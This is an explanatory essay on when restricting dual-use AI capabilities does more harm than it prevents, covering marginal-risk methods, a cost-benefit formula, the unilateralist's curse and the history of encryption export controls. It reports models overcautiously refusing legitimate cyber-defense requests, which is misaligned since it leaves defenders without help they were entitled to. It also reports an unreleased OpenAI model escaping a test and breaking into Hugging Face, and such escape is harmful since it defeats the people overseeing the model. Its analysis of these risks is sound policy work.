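# Can prohibiting a dangerous AI capability do more harm than it prevents?

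## What is restricted, by whom, and how a restriction can do harm

A restriction on an AI capability is a rule or decision that stops people from building, releasing or using it. Developers restrict capabilities by holding a model back or training it to refuse certain requests, and governments do so through bans, licences and export controls. A prohibition is a complete restriction. Restrictions are usually meant to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, terrorists and hostile states, but this is usually difficult because other people want the same capability for good reasons.

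Software security is the clearest case, because people who repair flaws in programs and people who exploit them both have to find them first, and a model that can do this helps both. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. An attacker with the same model could have found largely the same vulnerabilities.

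An ability of this kind is called dual-use because it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. The wording of a request seldom shows which end the user intends. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network, who could be planning an attack or trying to prevent one. They also describe a 2021 experiment with MegaSyn, a program that proposes molecules for new drugs and normally penalises toxic ones. Two researchers set it to reward toxicity instead, ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins. By the program's predictions, some were deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

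The decision can be wrong through over-restriction, which blocks what should have gone ahead, or under-reaction, which allows what should have been blocked. Both errors are hard to see afterwards, because there is no record of repairs that were never made or attacks that were never launched.

### From a ban on building to a blocked request

The table lists restrictions from most to least severe. An open-weight model, relevant to the last column, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

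| Restriction | What it means | Who can impose it | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building | Nobody may train the system | One state within its borders; a group of states for anything wider | Yes, by repeal, though the lost years of work do not come back |
| Removal of knowledge from training | The developer leaves dangerous material out of what the model learns from | The developer, or a regulator that requires it | Yes, by further training; with an open-weight model, skilled users can do this themselves |
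| Withholding a finished model | The developer trains the model and keeps it in-house | The developer or a government | Yes, at any time |
| Staged release | The developer publishes in steps, by size or by group of users, and studies the effects in between | The developer, sometimes by agreement with a government | The developer can speed up or stop, but cannot take back published parameters |
| Vetted access | Only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get the capability | The developer, or a regulator that requires it | Yes, user by user |
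| Blocking single requests | The model refuses, or a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers) steps in | The developer, or a regulator that requires it | Yes, by retraining the model or loosening the classifier |

A ban on building is the most demanding restriction to impose. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) notes that the US government cited China's likely refusal as a reason not to accept a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Compliance is even harder to check with AI systems. Anthropic, quoted in Quartz (2026), argued that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which criticizes the idea of a pause, says an effective one would involve worldwide surveillance and control of computing. A single state's ban would therefore leave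 gaps, and closing them would require controls that carry their own dangers.

Removing knowledge, unlike a refusal, is meant to make the model bad at the task. For example, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The model then lacks the ability for every user, including those with a good reason to want it.

Either a company or a government can withhold a finished model. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In June the US government had used export controls to block two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reports. Also in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the release of models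 that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Reversing a release is realistic only if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

Staged release and vetted access are often combined. OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in steps in 2019. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which federal agencies see a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer passes it to other "trusted partners". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The export-control action against Anthropic, which was compulsory, followed within the month.

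Even the mildest restriction blocks some legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from student teams who were defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague and evasive answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. The models refused more often when students said they had authorisation (21.8%) than when they did not mention it (11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. Newer models may behave differently. Since every request came from a defender, the study measures only false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. It does not measure how many attackers the same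 safeguards would have turned away, which matters just as much.

### The argument against a restriction

People who object to a particular restriction on these grounds rely, usually without spelling it out, on four premises:

1. The capability has large beneficial uses.
2. The restriction stops more good use than misuse, or moves the misuse elsewhere.
3. The loss exceeds the harm prevented.
4. No narrower restriction would do better.

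Therefore whoever imposed the restriction should lift it and put nothing in its place.

A prohibition does more harm than it prevents only if the capability has good uses, the restriction blocks them, and the lost benefits outweigh the harm prevented. Some capabilities have almost no good uses. Anderljung and Hazell's example is DeepNude, an application that removes the clothes from photographs of people, and its disappearance would be no loss. Some restrictions fall mainly on misuse, as when a developer investigates only the accounts that keep producing suspicious material. Comparing the number of good and bad requests blocked isn't enough either, because one misuse can do more harm than a great many uses do good. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance between preventing misuse and allowing use the misuse-use tradeoff. A filter on a chemistry model might turn away a thousand students for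 every poisoner and still be worth having, if the poisoner would have killed enough people.

People tend to forget the premise about narrower restrictions. Suppose a filter on a drug-discovery model blocks all highly toxic compounds, and so blocks researchers who want to develop antidotes. That is a good reason to set up an approval process for those researchers, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest, but not a good reason to switch off the filter.

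Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that cyberattackers already have open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones, and can strip out the safety training. They are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse and cut them off. Saxe concludes that limits on closed models fall mostly on defenders, who outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check their software before they ship it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a cruder version of the argument in a public post quoted by Fortune, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle "without issue".

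Both make a claim about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The claim holds only to the extent that the existing tools match the one being released. A gap of a few months matters little if defenders need years to use a capability, but it matters a lot if they can repair the worst flaws in weeks.

Saxe's proposal is also less sweeping than the essay's title. Saxe would make the strongest cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. But a company that closes an abuser's account is still restricting who can use a capability. The proposal therefore implies that a narrower restriction is better than none, and the essay is a case for light restrictions over heavy ones.

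### Ways a restriction can do harm

- Lost benefits: a language model that may not write about violence at all cannot help a student analyse a war novel.
- Weaker defenders: in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to analyse a break-in with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work.
- Displacement to less watched tools: state-backed hackers whom the leading AI companies had banned moved to models on their own machines, according to Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*.
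- Power in few hands: the most extreme scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to vetted access, leaves a capability to its developers and to governments alone.
- Less learning from use: academics who lose access to the strongest models can no longer examine their limits and effects, as Anderljung and Hazell warn.
- Loss of trust in the rule-maker: the action against Anthropic set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

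Concentration of power can also take milder forms. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that "trusted partners" under the June order could get new models before their competitors, and that nobody has yet defined who qualifies.

Critics of safeguards often cite the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff had to submit real attack commands for analysis, and that commercial models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from intruders. The staff therefore switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. Bianco, who writes for the security vendor Cisco, says the switch delayed the response. Most organisations would lack the skill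 Hugging Face had to make the switch.

That is good evidence that a safeguard can get in a defender's way during an emergency, but no evidence that restrictions drive attackers to other tools. Bianco recounts that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's safeguards. The only user the safeguards drove to another tool was the victim. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

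### How much misuse simply moves

Displacement occurs when users, legitimate or malicious, switch from a restricted tool to another that does the same thing. If displacement were complete, a restriction would only inconvenience the people who obey it. Bianco gives no figures for the remark about state-backed hackers, and the better measurements of displacement come from outside AI.

Some American states have laws that make pornography websites check their visitors' ages. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared internet searches in those states with an estimate, built from states without such laws, of what people would otherwise have searched for. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for a large site that ignored the law had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPN services,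 which can disguise a user's location, by 23.6%. Many people moved to a less regulated site, but some seem to have given up. The rise does not cancel the fall, because the percentages start from different totals, and the researchers conclude that overall consumption probably went down.

Criminologists have found less displacement than that. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting. Crime usually did not move elsewhere. When it did, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved. Sometimes crime also fell beyond the measure's original target.

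AI is probably more like the websites than the burglaries, because a hacker who loses an account can download an open-weight model, while a thief who meets a better lock has to find another street. But running a large open-weight model well takes hardware and some expertise, which a state-backed team has and an amateur may lack. If that is right, restrictions on hosted models will stop working first against the most skilled attackers and last against the people who most needed the help. Displacement also depends on having a substitute. A banned user has none while only one company has the capability, so the restriction weakens as rivals catch up.

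### What a restriction can buy

The most common reason given for a restriction is that it gains time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the dangers. How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a hypothetical developer that gives a flaw-finding system to vetted security researchers and open-source programmers before anyone else, so that they can repair widely used software first. This gives defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. If nobody makes the repairs in that time, the head start only postpones the attack. Anthropic followed roughly this order of release in 2026. It held its Mythos model back from wide release, then brought out Fable as a public version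 with safeguards, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026).

A restriction can also reduce the number of people capable of an attack, even if some can get around it. The researchers who used MegaSyn to design toxic molecules had built it from public data and software, so a determined chemist could build another. Anderljung and Hazell still think limits on such models are worthwhile, because fewer people could then cause harm and because the owner of a hosted model can keep a log that the police can use.

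The last gain is avoiding harm that nobody can undo. A developer who has been too cautious can release the model later, but the release of an open-weight model can't be reversed even if severe misuse follows, as Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. Safeguards inside the download don't help much. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The inability to reverse a release is a reason to start strict and loosen later, and it is strongest where the feared harm is a mass poisoning or an epidemic. It is weaker where waiting also does permanent damage. For example, a hospital that loses patients' records in a ransomware attack because it lacked the right tool won't get them back when the developer relaxes the rules.

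## How to weigh a restriction against the harm it prevents

Deciding whether to impose a restriction means estimating how much misuse it would prevent and how much good use it would block. The available methods don't give a reliable number, but they show which facts the answer depends on, often only one or two.

### Early and late measures

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain with three stages. Someone gets the capabilities to do harm, uses them to cause harm, and then faces any consequences. A society can intervene at each stage. With pornographic deepfakes, for example, a developer can build an image generator that won't produce sexual images, a social media platform can find the fakes and stop people from sharing them, and a court can punish the person who made them.

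Restricting the capability is the earliest measure and usually the bluntest, because the developer knows least about the user's intentions at that point. A police officer who reads a threatening letter knows far more about the writer's purpose than the shopkeeper who sold the paper. Under the misuse-use tradeoff, the closer a restriction is to the capability itself, the more legitimate use it tends to prevent. It should also stop more misuse, since attackers can't misuse a tool they never get, but only while they can't get an equivalent tool elsewhere. Anderljung and Hazell make only the claim about lost legitimate use.

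They suggest judging a restriction by two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The targetedness ratio is the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on use. (The paper's equation defines it this way, but its verbal definition inverts the fraction.) If the product of the two ratios is greater than one, the restriction does more good than harm. Suppose a filter stops 80% of misuse and 5% of legitimate use. Its targetedness ratio is 16, so it does more good than harm if the total benefit from legitimate use is less than 16 times the total harm from misuse. If few users are attackers, most of the requests it blocks may still be harmless.

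Anderljung and Hazell would rather deal with misuse at the later stages where possible. They think restrictions on capabilities make most sense when some or all of these conditions hold:

- The harm from misuse is very large.
- Measures at the later stages don't work well enough alone.
- The restriction can leave most legitimate users alone.

A blunt restriction doesn't meet the last condition, so the case for it has to rest on the other two. Nuclear weapons meet both, since the destruction is enormous and there is little defence once someone has launched one. Spear phishing, in which a criminal tricks a particular person into revealing a password with a convincing message, is a much worse candidate for a blunt restriction. These messages look a lot like ordinary business email, so a model that refused to write them would often refuse to write legitimate email too. Email providers can also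 use similar models to detect the fraudulent messages when they arrive.

Stopping misuse can also increase legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it. Fewer people would then use email.

### What a release adds

A restriction prevents only the harm that people could not have done anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating this marginal risk. They had open-weight models in mind, but the steps are just as useful for other releases:

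1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already, without the model.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

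Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse in early 2024, with different results. They judged the marginal risk to be low when people used open-weight models to look for flaws in software. Automated tools for this had long existed, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange input until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search with an open-weight model. They considered the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, but open-weight image models allowed someone with no skill to make such images of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone. Victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to think of.

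The low estimate for software flaws depended on the assumption, stated under the last step, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The estimate is also two years older than Mozilla's work with Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone applying it to 2026 models has to go through the steps again.

The steps also help explain why experts disagree. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their list and found that six left something out. One researcher might show that a language model gives accurate information about pandemic viruses, and another might answer that the same information is on the internet. Both can be right, because they are addressing different steps.

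Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, doesn't count what people lose if the developer withholds the model, and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

Other researchers have tried to put numbers on the steps. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers first estimate the risk if nobody used language models, mostly from historical frequencies and incident reports, with experts reviewing each scenario. They then estimate the risk with language models in use, and the difference is the marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing to espionage. Historical data is somewhat useful for estimating the risk of ransomware, but much less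 so for an attack that has never happened. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, notes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that numerical estimates of the most extreme AI risks often come from experts rather than historical data.

### The choice of baseline

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is chosen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, such as one with 2023 technology, with the present world, including the most dangerous models already available. If developers use the present world as the baseline, each new model can look safe because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk grows to a level that nobody would have accepted in a single step. The Frontier Model Forum calls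 this "risk creep", but it also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal risk as an excuse, arguing that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't entitled to carry on because another laboratory is equally careless. One reader replied with an example of how misleading a small marginal risk can be. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The overall chance of disaster is about 89%, but it would still be 86% with only two developers, so each developer adds less than three percentage points.

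The blogger is right that this excuses nobody, but marginal risk is still the right measure for predicting what a restriction will achieve. In the reader's example, a rule that binds only one of the three developers lowers the risk by three points, however reckless that developer is, while a rule that binds all three removes the whole 89%. Much of the disagreement about whether a restriction is pointless is therefore about how many developers it could cover.

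*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had explicitly or implicitly included comparisons with rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

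Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make this judgement reliably, since it knows little about what its rivals' models can do or how well their safeguards work. Even if the company had perfect information, the risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using the two together. Attackers often won't know about the rival's model, and may use the best-known one. Williams and colleagues also think a second model would probably help attackers, because models have different strengths.

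These conditions also help test David Sacks's argument that Chinese models make limits on American ones pointless. His argument is weaker when applied to an angry teenager who has used only one chatbot than to a professional hacking group that follows new releases.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) refine the method for models that anyone can alter. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models. They think a developer should measure what a model can do after a skilled attacker has removed its safeguards and trained it further, then compare that with what existing tools can do. A model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. They also want developers to review periodically whether small increases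 in risk have added up over several releases. They point out that the danger depends on the society as well as the model, so a country where DNA suppliers check their orders can tolerate a more capable biology model than one where they don't.

### A formula for comparing restrictions

None of these methods puts the harm prevented and the benefit lost into the same calculation along with the side costs. The following formula, which is purely illustrative and comes from none of the works above, does so:

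net gain per month = sH − lD − C

H is the expected harm from misuse in a month without the restriction, and s is the share of that harm the restriction prevents, after allowing for attackers who switch to something else. D is the value of legitimate use in the same month, and l is the share of that value people lose. C covers side costs such as enforcement and loss of trust in the rule-maker. H, D and C are in the same unit, such as money or years of healthy life. Without C, the result is positive exactly when Anderljung and Hazell's value ratio (H/D) multiplied by their targetedness ratio (s/l) is greater than one.

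Suppose H is 100, D is 60 and C is 5. Vetted access stops half the harm and loses 30% of the benefit. A total ban stops only 60% of the harm, because some attackers find another way, and loses all the benefit. The table shows the net gain for these figures and two variations.

| Situation | Vetted access | Total ban |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 50 − 18 − 5 = 27 | 60 − 60 − 5 = −5 |
| An equal model is freely available, so s falls to 0.05 | 5 − 18 − 5 = −18 | 5 − 60 − 5 = −60 |
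| A small chance of catastrophe raises H to 200 | 100 − 18 − 5 = 77 | 120 − 60 − 5 = 55 |

With the starting figures, the ban does more harm than it prevents because it removes all the good from legitimate use but only part of the harm from misuse. This holds even though misuse does more harm than legitimate use does good. But a small change in H would reverse the result. If H were 110 instead of 100, the ban would come out one point ahead, and nobody can estimate the misuse of a new capability to within 10%. Vetted access has more room for error because it comes out ahead as long as it stops more than 23% of the harm.

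Once an equally capable model is freely available, vetted access loses 18 a month. This assumes that attackers switch to the free model while legitimate users don't, perhaps because their employers forbid it or they lack the skill that Hugging Face's staff had. If legitimate users switched just as easily, and l also fell to 0.05, the loss would be only 3, mostly from the restriction's side effects. The free model makes the restriction useless in both cases, but the restriction does serious damage only when attackers can switch more easily than legitimate users.

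A 1% chance each month of a catastrophe that does harm of 10,000 would add 100 to the expected harm, raising H to 200. The ban would then gain 55 and vetted access 77, so someone who compared the ban only with doing nothing would impose it and miss the larger gain. The ban becomes the better choice only when H passes 420, because it stops just ten percentage points more of the harm than vetted access does and loses 42 more in benefits.

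The formula counts by the month because s falls as rivals catch up, so a restriction that was justified when it was imposed can stop being justified within months. The formula also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. A patient who goes without a new drug because of the restriction gets no compensation from the people it saved from poisoning. The total can be positive even if this is unfair.

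### When it pays to wait

Weighing benefit and harm month by month works badly for a release that nobody can undo, because the release affects every later month. Suppose that publishing an open-weight model brings a benefit of 60, with a 10% chance that it also does harm of 500. Publishing now has an expected value of 60 − 0.1 × 500 = 10. Suppose the developer can instead wait and find out whether the model is harmful, and that waiting loses 10 whatever the result. The developer then publishes the model if it is harmless, which is 90% likely, and otherwise keeps it back. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44, so it is better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

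Real tests are imperfect, but they don't have to be very good. If they missed half of the harmful models, waiting would still be worth 22. A delay without tests has no benefit, because the developer faces the same gamble later and has lost 10 by waiting.

The advantage of waiting depends heavily on the release being irreversible. Suppose the developer hosts the model, notices the damage early and withdraws the model after a tenth of the harm, 50 instead of 500. Releasing it at once is then worth about 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 = 49, slightly more than waiting. This is a reason to treat hosted models more leniently than open-weight ones of the same ability, as long as the developer is watching for harm and the harm builds up slowly enough to notice.

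Waiting is also useless if another company publishes an equal model in the meantime, because the world takes the risk anyway and gets only the drawbacks of the delay. With these figures, waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of this is above about 77%. But a longer wait gives rivals more time, which matters a great deal for proposals to pause work on superintelligence.

The calculation also assumes that whoever imposed the delay will end it once the answer is known. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large sums preparing to regulate, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and acquiring flexible legal powers. This preparation takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.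 The plan preserves the option to restrict models later, rather than the option to release a model that has been held back. It suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, which no government can recall after release.

### Precaution and its risks

People who want to restrict something before its risks are understood often appeal to the precautionary principle. The strictest version forbids any action that might endanger public health or safety until its proponent has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precautions carry risks too. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain leaves patients sick in the meantime, so the principle, taken literally, would forbid both selling the drug and withholding it.

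Winter and Bullock object to the strict version on the same grounds. They suggest that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that nuclear plants would have prevented. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. That is close to an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and one could use the formula above to do it.

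Defenders of precaution reply that catastrophic and irreversible harm deserves extra weight. Some go further and treat the extinction of all life as an infinite cost, which would outweigh any finite benefit, however small the chance. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits could be just as large, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely if research continued in authoritarian states. Their first point works well against the claim of infinite cost, because comparing two infinite amounts can't show which is greater.

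This argument works less well against the more modest view that a catastrophe should count for more than its size multiplied by its probability, but only by a finite amount. There are good reasons for that view. After an extinction, people can't repair the damage or do better next time, as they can after an ordinary mistake. Estimates of events that have never happened are also especially unreliable.

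Giving the catastrophe extra weight does not automatically favour a ban. In the earlier example, counting the catastrophe three times raises H to 400. The ban then gains 175 a month and vetted access gains 177. Evidence would favour the ban if it showed that the ban stops a much larger share of the catastrophe than vetting does, for example because a single stolen password could defeat the vetting.

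### One approval or one veto

So far we have considered only one decision-maker, but several companies may have the same capability, and any one of them can release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that this leads to too many releases even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

Suppose five developers each consider publishing a model that would in fact do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes. In general, if N actors judge independently and each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The outcome depends on whoever has the most optimistic estimate,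 and the more actors there are, the more optimistic that estimate is likely to be. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse reverses when any one of several actors can block a decision. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If five regulators must all approve an AI model, and each independently makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, a harmful model would get through only once in 100,000 cases, because all five would have to approve it by mistake. But they would also block 41% of beneficial models, because one mistaken rejection is enough.

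A majority vote among the five developers would reduce the chance of either mistake to under 1%. All these figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent. Developers who rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and then a vote among five is hardly better than one developer's judgment.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone who could act or block alone should be more reluctant to do so. That person can share evidence with the others, demand a larger expected benefit before going ahead, or accept the decision of a vote or an existing institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines that allowed the work to continue.

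The main objection to deferring to peers is that much progress has come from people who ignored them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when people were perhaps too deferential. They think scientists now need less encouragement because they win prizes for originality. Their argument seems more convincing for irreversible actions than for those that others can correct.

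When a model's effects cross borders, the most permissive country decides for everyone, so obeying national law doesn't solve the problem. One government's approval is enough to make an open-weight model available almost everywhere. By contrast, a company selling access to a hosted model in a single country may need approval from several agencies there, any of which can refuse. Developers can therefore release too many dangerous open-weight models even while regulators block too many useful hosted ones.

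## Export controls on encryption and hacking tools, 1990s to 2017

Long before governments applied export controls to AI, they used them to keep software from people who might misuse it. Two of these attempts are old enough for their long-run effects to be fairly clear. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and later about 40 countries agreed to restrict exports of hacking tools.

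### Deliberately weak encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and until 1996 US law classed encryption products as munitions. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes some odd results. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a book on cryptography and a disk containing the programs printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. Posting a program on the internet also counted as exporting it. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, spent three years under investigation because copies had reached foreigners.

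The rules covered only encryption tools, so anyone could send an encrypted message abroad. Companies could usually export the tools only in an "export-grade" version, which had short keys. In 1994 the limit was 40 bits, with some leniency for financial software. There are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible 40-bit keys, and a computer that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 128-bit key would take the same computer about 10^22 years.

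Web software also uses RSA, a method that lets two strangers set up a shared key over an open line. Export rules limited RSA keys to 512 bits. RSA needs longer keys than ciphers that an attacker has to break by trying every key, because an attacker can break RSA by finding the two prime numbers whose product is in the key. For a 512-bit key, that product has about 155 digits.

According to Kehl and colleagues, US officials wanted export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad because they feared losing the intelligence they got from reading foreign targets' communications. Export-grade products could keep out a casual snoop but not the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the government.

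The rules also affected Americans. Microsoft, Apple and Lotus made separate versions for foreign customers, but many companies couldn't afford to, so they sold the weak version at home too. According to Georgia Tech's *Peter Swire in the Scientific American*, Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government intended such an effect with its 2026 order against Anthropic.

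Foreign buyers had alternatives to American encryption products. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, cites several studies that found hundreds of encryption products from outside the United States. Computerwoche reports that some American research groups moved their encryption work to countries such as Finland and Ireland. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Nobody could check the projection because the government dropped most of the controls within two years.

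The US government gave up its export controls on encryption reluctantly. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but leave the government with a copy of each key. The following year the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the government's access. The government then offered to allow exports with longer keys if companies kept copies of the keys that the police could obtain, but it dropped that condition too after industry and campaigners objected. In September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all export limits on retail encryption products, and the new rules took effect at the start of 2000. Blaze points out that Congress never voted on any of this during the 1990s. Officials could loosen the controls without Congress, which made them unusually easy to reverse in theory.

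### FREAK and Logjam

Software still supported the weak encryption after the rules ended. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, included export-grade modes so that American companies could sell their software abroad. Leaving these modes on a server seemed harmless because a browser and a server begin each connection by choosing the strongest method that both support. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green lists three assumptions behind this view, all of which turned out to be wrong: browsers would choose strong encryption anyway, almost no servers still offered the weak kind, and breaking a 512-bit key for every connection was too much work.

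Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe how they tested TLS software by sending it messages in the wrong order. Some programs accepted a 512-bit key that they had never asked for. This was the basis of the FREAK attack, which the researchers announced in March 2015. It requires an attacker who controls part of the network between a user and a website, such as the wireless router in a café:

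1. The browser asks the website for a normal RSA connection, and the attacker changes this to a request for export-grade RSA.
2. The website sends a weak key with a genuine signature, and the browser accepts it.
3. The attacker factors the key, which took a few hours on rented computers.
4. The attacker can now impersonate the website and read whatever the user sends, including passwords.

Many servers kept the same weak key for days, so the attacker could break it in advance. Most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop browsers had the flaw.

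Logjam followed two months later. It exploited the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, another way to set up a shared key. The fault was in the protocol itself. The server's signature did not cover the choice of method, so a browser could mistake a weak exchange for a normal one. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number, and many servers use the same one. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week on calculations for each of the two most common 512-bit primes, after which they could break a connection that used either prime in about 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable servers, 92% used one of the two.

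Both teams' scans showed that the weak modes were still common 15 years after the rules had ended. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 26.3% of all servers offering secure web connections accepted export-grade RSA on the day of the FREAK announcement. The share was 36.7% among servers with certificates that browsers trust and 9.6% among the million most popular sites. Adrian and colleagues found that Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular sites. The export rules were meant to protect American security, but a week after the FREAK announcement they still left US government sites open to attack, including those of the Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

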